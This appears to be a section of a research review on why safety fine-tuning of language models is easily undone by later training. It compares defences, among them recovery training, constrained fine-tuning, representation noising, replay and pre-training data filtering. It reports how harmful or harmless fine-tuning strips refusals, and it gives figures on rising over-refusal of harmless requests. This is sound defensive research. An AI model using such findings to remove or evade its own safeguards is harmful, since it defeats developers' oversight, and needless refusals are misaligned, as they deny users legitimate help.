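The speed with which later training undoes safety tuning doesn't show that the tuning was shallow, because a new training run depends only on the current weights (unless it also inherits the optimiser's state). Two models with identical weights will lose their refusals at the same speed under the same later training, even if one reached those weights by lazy training and the other by learning features. The speed can therefore be evidence about the model's state before the later training, but not about how the model reached that state.

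Relearning speed can help distinguish reweighting from feature learning, as the two-weight model f(x) = a · b · x shows. Here a is the strength of a feature and b links it to the output. Suppose safety tuning has to raise the product ab to 1. If pre-training left a strong feature with a = 10 and b = 0, safety tuning only has to raise b to about 0.1. Later training can undo this by moving b back to zero, which leaves the feature intact, and the model can relearn the link as quickly as it did the first time. If both weights start at 0.1, safety tuning has to build the feature by raising both to 1. Undoing that shrinks both weights, and relearning takes as long as the original learning did.

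On this model, recovery from 10 examples suggests that harmless fine-tuning broke the link between a feature and refusals but left the feature in place. But a feature learned in safety tuning could survive too. In a real network, one feature can affect many outputs, and later training may remove its effect on refusals without removing the feature. Fast recovery therefore shows that something useful survived, but not whether it came from pre-training or safety tuning.

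How quickly safety is lost may also depend on the kind of training that follows. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks trained on a series of tasks forget little in the lazy regime and much more when they learn features. Safety may therefore be lost quickly because the later training changes features, rather than because the safety training was shallow. But the study concerns continual learning in general, and its findings may not apply to fine-tuning on a hundred similar instructions, which is an unusual second task.

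In the curvature account, how later training reaches the sensitive directions depends on whether it is lazy or changes the model's features. If it is exactly lazy, the weights can move only along combinations of the new examples' initial gradients. Training could still drift into the sensitive directions if individual gradients have components along them that cancel out on average. If every example's gradient is perpendicular to those directions, lazy training can't reach them, so any drift must come from changes in the features. Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring each example's gradient separately before training.

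The rebound theory assumes a roughly stable kernel, which is close to the lazy regime. Huang and colleagues' formula describes the later training and can apply around any starting weights, so a model that learned new safety features could still lose its refusals through lazy fine-tuning, especially if it always refuses in the same words. They infer that lasting alignment probably requires leaving the lazy regime, but that doesn't follow directly.

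The recovery experiment lacks a control that would help show where the surviving features came from. Researchers could give the same 10 safety examples to a model that never had safety tuning and to one that lost it, after matching how often the two refuse. If both learn equally fast, features from pre-training are enough to explain the recovery. Huang and colleagues found faster relearning, which suggests that safety tuning leaves something behind, but this may be only a memory of the wording, since their models saw the same kind of answers again. Training on refusals in a completely new style would test this, because remembered wording would help little.

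## Can safety training be made to last?

If safety training is easy to undo because it is shallow, deeper training should last longer. Researchers have tried to deepen it by extending its effects further into the reply and to earlier layers of the network, and by starting it during pre-training.

Whether safety training lasts depends on the purpose of any later training and who runs it. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task can weaken refusals by accident. Someone deliberately trying to remove refusals can choose the training data and continue until it works. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can build safeguards into the process, but once it releases the weights, it can't build them into fine-tuning that others run.

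### Practising recovery from a bad start

Qi and colleagues had found that aligned and base models differ mostly over the first few tokens of a reply, so they tried to extend the difference further. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama-2 7B Chat to refuse at once. The other half, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to break off and refuse. They also trained it on ordinary instructions and its own earlier answers to them, which helped preserve its other behaviour.

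The training did reach deeper. The KL divergence from the base model rose over the later tokens of harmful answers. When a reply was already 40 tokens into a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and recovery-trained models on new data, with and without a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The attack success rates were:

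| Later training | Original | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 51.5% |

Recovery training helped in every row, as the shallow account predicts. But on summaries and database queries, a gentler start to fine-tuning protected the original model almost as well without making its safety any deeper. Most of the damage happens early. In one run on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the chat model tends to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples begin with the answer. The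 first updates are therefore large and may disturb refusals too.

Warm-up gave no protection against harmful data, and after recovery training the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. The recovery-trained model was also trained on ordinary refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from depth.

### Protecting the opening instead

Qi and colleagues also tried leaving safety shallow and protecting the first five tokens during later fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

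w = 2 / (1 + (p_tuned / p_aligned)^β)

where p_tuned and p_aligned are the token's probabilities under the current model and the original aligned one. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 if it comes first, 0.02 if it is one of the next four, and 0.89 if it comes later.

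With this constraint and a warm-up, training on the 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate only to 4.6%. Fine-tuning on mathematics still worked, though accuracy reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Setting β to 2 for every token reduced that accuracy to 2.1%.

This is evidence that safety need not be deep to last. Safety confined to the opening survived because the constraint kept later training from changing the opening much. However, the method requires control over that training, and anyone who has the weights can train without the constraint.

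### Reasoning about the request first

Newer methods teach the model to judge a request before answering it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before a final answer. After a short round of SFT, reinforcement learning rewards the model for assessing the request's safety, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving a useful answer. Another language model grades the responses.

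Safety tuning can weaken a model's mathematics and coding, so each update also removes any part of the safety gradient, g_s, that conflicts with the gradient for general reasoning, g_r:

g_new = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r

If g_s is (1, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), which no longer works against reasoning. This guarantee holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

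The share of jailbreak prompts that a 7-billion-parameter model handled safely rose from 53.2% to 98.4%, while its average score on general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The method also raised DeepSeek-R1's score for safe reasoning from 38.0% to 73.0%. With 671 billion parameters, that model is far larger than most in this field of research. However, the training also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In one comparison, the starting model refused 4.7% of them and the trained model refused 22.3%, even though its training included harmless requests that looked dangerous.

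Sun and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low in replies to general prompts. They call this deep alignment. But the training also teaches a set pattern of assessing the request, identifying the intent, justifying a decision, refusing and offering an alternative. A set format can raise the divergence throughout a reply without any deeper judgement, just as training a model to use British spelling can.

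*ShallowDefend* does the opposite, concentrating safety in one short span, the decision to comply or refuse that the model writes after assessing the request. The divergence described earlier fades after that decision. One version of the training rewards the model only for writing the right decision label, as long as some reply follows it. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average safety score from 59.9% to 90.4% on conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, but refusals of harmless requests on one test also rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

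Most of the safety comes from the decision. Safety fell much more when the researchers left the decision out of the format than when they left out the assessment. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even before the reinforcement learning.

A good defence against jailbreaks can therefore have either KL profile. Both papers mainly test jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights, so they provide little evidence about whether the defences would survive later fine-tuning. The *ShallowDefend* design may be easy to undo, since any later training that changed the decision would probably change the whole reply.

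### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared how different kinds of training build refusal inside a model in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that first reason about the request's safety, and with ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model. The first figure in each cell below is the attack success rate on jailbreak prompts, and the second is the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model refused.

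| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO blocked the most jailbreaks. On these prompts, reasoning mainly helped the models avoid refusing harmless requests, but on another set of attacks it cut Llama's attack success rate from 34.3% to 6.7%.

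The researchers then found each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, SFT and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations was strongest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after SFT, while the effects after ORPO were spread across several other blocks.

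Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not just the data, shapes how a model computes refusal, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. The two kinds of SFT use the same method and differ in their data, specifically the answers they train on. ORPO used about 11,000 prompts instead of 20,000, and its data also included rejected answers. The safer conclusion is that models can learn to refuse similar requests through different internal computations.

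The paper's main experiments cover jailbreaks and direct edits to activations, so they don't test whether refusal lasts longer when more of the network contributes to it. Spreading refusal across components may protect it less against fine-tuning than against an edit to one component, because fine-tuning can change every component at once.

### Removing harmful representations

Representation noising tries to make harmful behaviour hard to relearn. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train a model to minimise

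L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the usual loss on harmless text. Subtracting L_harmful makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. L_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it should erase the information that later training could use to restore the harmful behaviour.

They applied this to Llama-2 7B Chat and then trained the model on harmful answers in six runs of varying strength. A classifier gave the original chat model an average harmfulness score of 0.05. After training on the harmful answers, the undefended model scored 0.47 to 0.74 and the defended one 0.08 to 0.13. Extra training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks as well as before.

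Rosati and colleagues tested whether depth mattered by freezing some layers while they installed the defence. The defence failed completely when roughly the first ten layers were frozen, and scores after tampering returned to about 0.73. It still worked when the last twelve were frozen, with scores of 0.10 to 0.13. This is some of the best evidence that resistance to tampering needs changes early in the network. Oddly, in one test, freezing only the last layer let the score reach 0.67, yet freezing the last twelve, which include that layer, kept it at 0.13. The defence may be quite sensitive to small changes in how it is trained.

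The defense changes the network deeply, but it can still be fragile. Stronger training, more data, or harmful questions from a different source than those used to build the defense can defeat it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken it. After the defended model had trained on one harmless dataset, the same tampering raised its score to 0.27 instead of 0.08.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. The best-known version is TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues (2024). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that later studies found TAR had trouble resisting fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable. They also say that further training can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps. This may be partly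 because developers can simulate only some of the attacks that someone might try.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which trains low-rank updates to push the model's internal activations for harmful text away from their original directions. It worked well at first, but fine-tuning the model on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective.

### Preserving safety during later training

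Continual learning is the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as the old task. They safety-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics problems, using several methods to preserve refusals:

- **DER** stores some safety prompts with the safe model's logits, and penalises the new model for moving away from those logits.
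- **A-GEM** also stores safety examples, and removes any part of an update that would increase the loss on them.
- **LwF** stores no safety examples. It keeps the model's final internal states on the new data close to those of the safe model.
- **EWC** penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's Fisher information for the safety task.

| Method | Attack success, harmless data | 10% harmful data | 30% harmful data | Mathematics accuracy, harmless data |
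|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | not tested | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | not tested | not tested | 23.8% |

DER did best overall, and with 10% harmful data it needed only 50 stored examples to keep the attack success rate to 3.5%. In that setting, the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

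DER could work even if safety training is shallow. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with as few as 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on harmless data, and replay may make the same repair continuously. DER suits a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, even if some of them upload harmful data, but it offers no protection once someone else controls the training.

EWC's weak result counts against its approximation of the Fisher matrix more than against Springer and colleagues' theory that refusals depend on a few directions with high Fisher information. If the theory is right, penalising movement in those directions should protect refusals. But EWC penalises changes to each weight separately. If refusals depend on one direction spread evenly across n weights, EWC's penalty for movement along it is only 1/n of the penalty under the full Fisher matrix. Strengthening EWC's penalty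 might not be a good solution, since EWC already cut coding performance from 20.7% to 8.5%.

### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

The methods so far start from a model that already has the harmful ability, while filtering the pre-training text tries to stop the model from acquiring it. If this works, later training data has to contain the knowledge itself to create the ability, rather than just enough information to select an ability that was suppressed.

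O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version used a classifier to check flagged documents from the final phase of pre-training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

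The researchers tested the models on questions about related but less dangerous biology. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't decline.

The filtered models' ignorance also lasted much longer under further training than that of models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left it unchanged. The models substantially resisted deliberate training on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms and that extending it would cost little. They think obtaining good data would be harder, noting that the dataset and tests they used reportedly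 cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information it receives later. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a passage with the answer. The models were also small and had no instruction tuning. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

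### Teaching good behaviour from the start

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues (both 2025) that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. After safety tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien's team tested variants of one of Maini's models, filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune towards harm.

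Their explanation is that dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be toxic or to attempt a harmful request. If so, filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model lastingly without making its refusals last. Maini's and Li's teams suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, which is a reason to keep some harmful material in pre-training and add examples of how to respond to it.

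Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity also supports teaching good behaviour early, since it implies that refusals should last longer if they are part of a large body of pre-training text than if they come from a small dataset added afterwards. But the theory is only an analogy for later fine-tuning, so this prediction should be tested separately.

In the final phase of pre-training, O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to retrain. The models relearned slightly more slowly, but their scores on the biology tests often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the answers.
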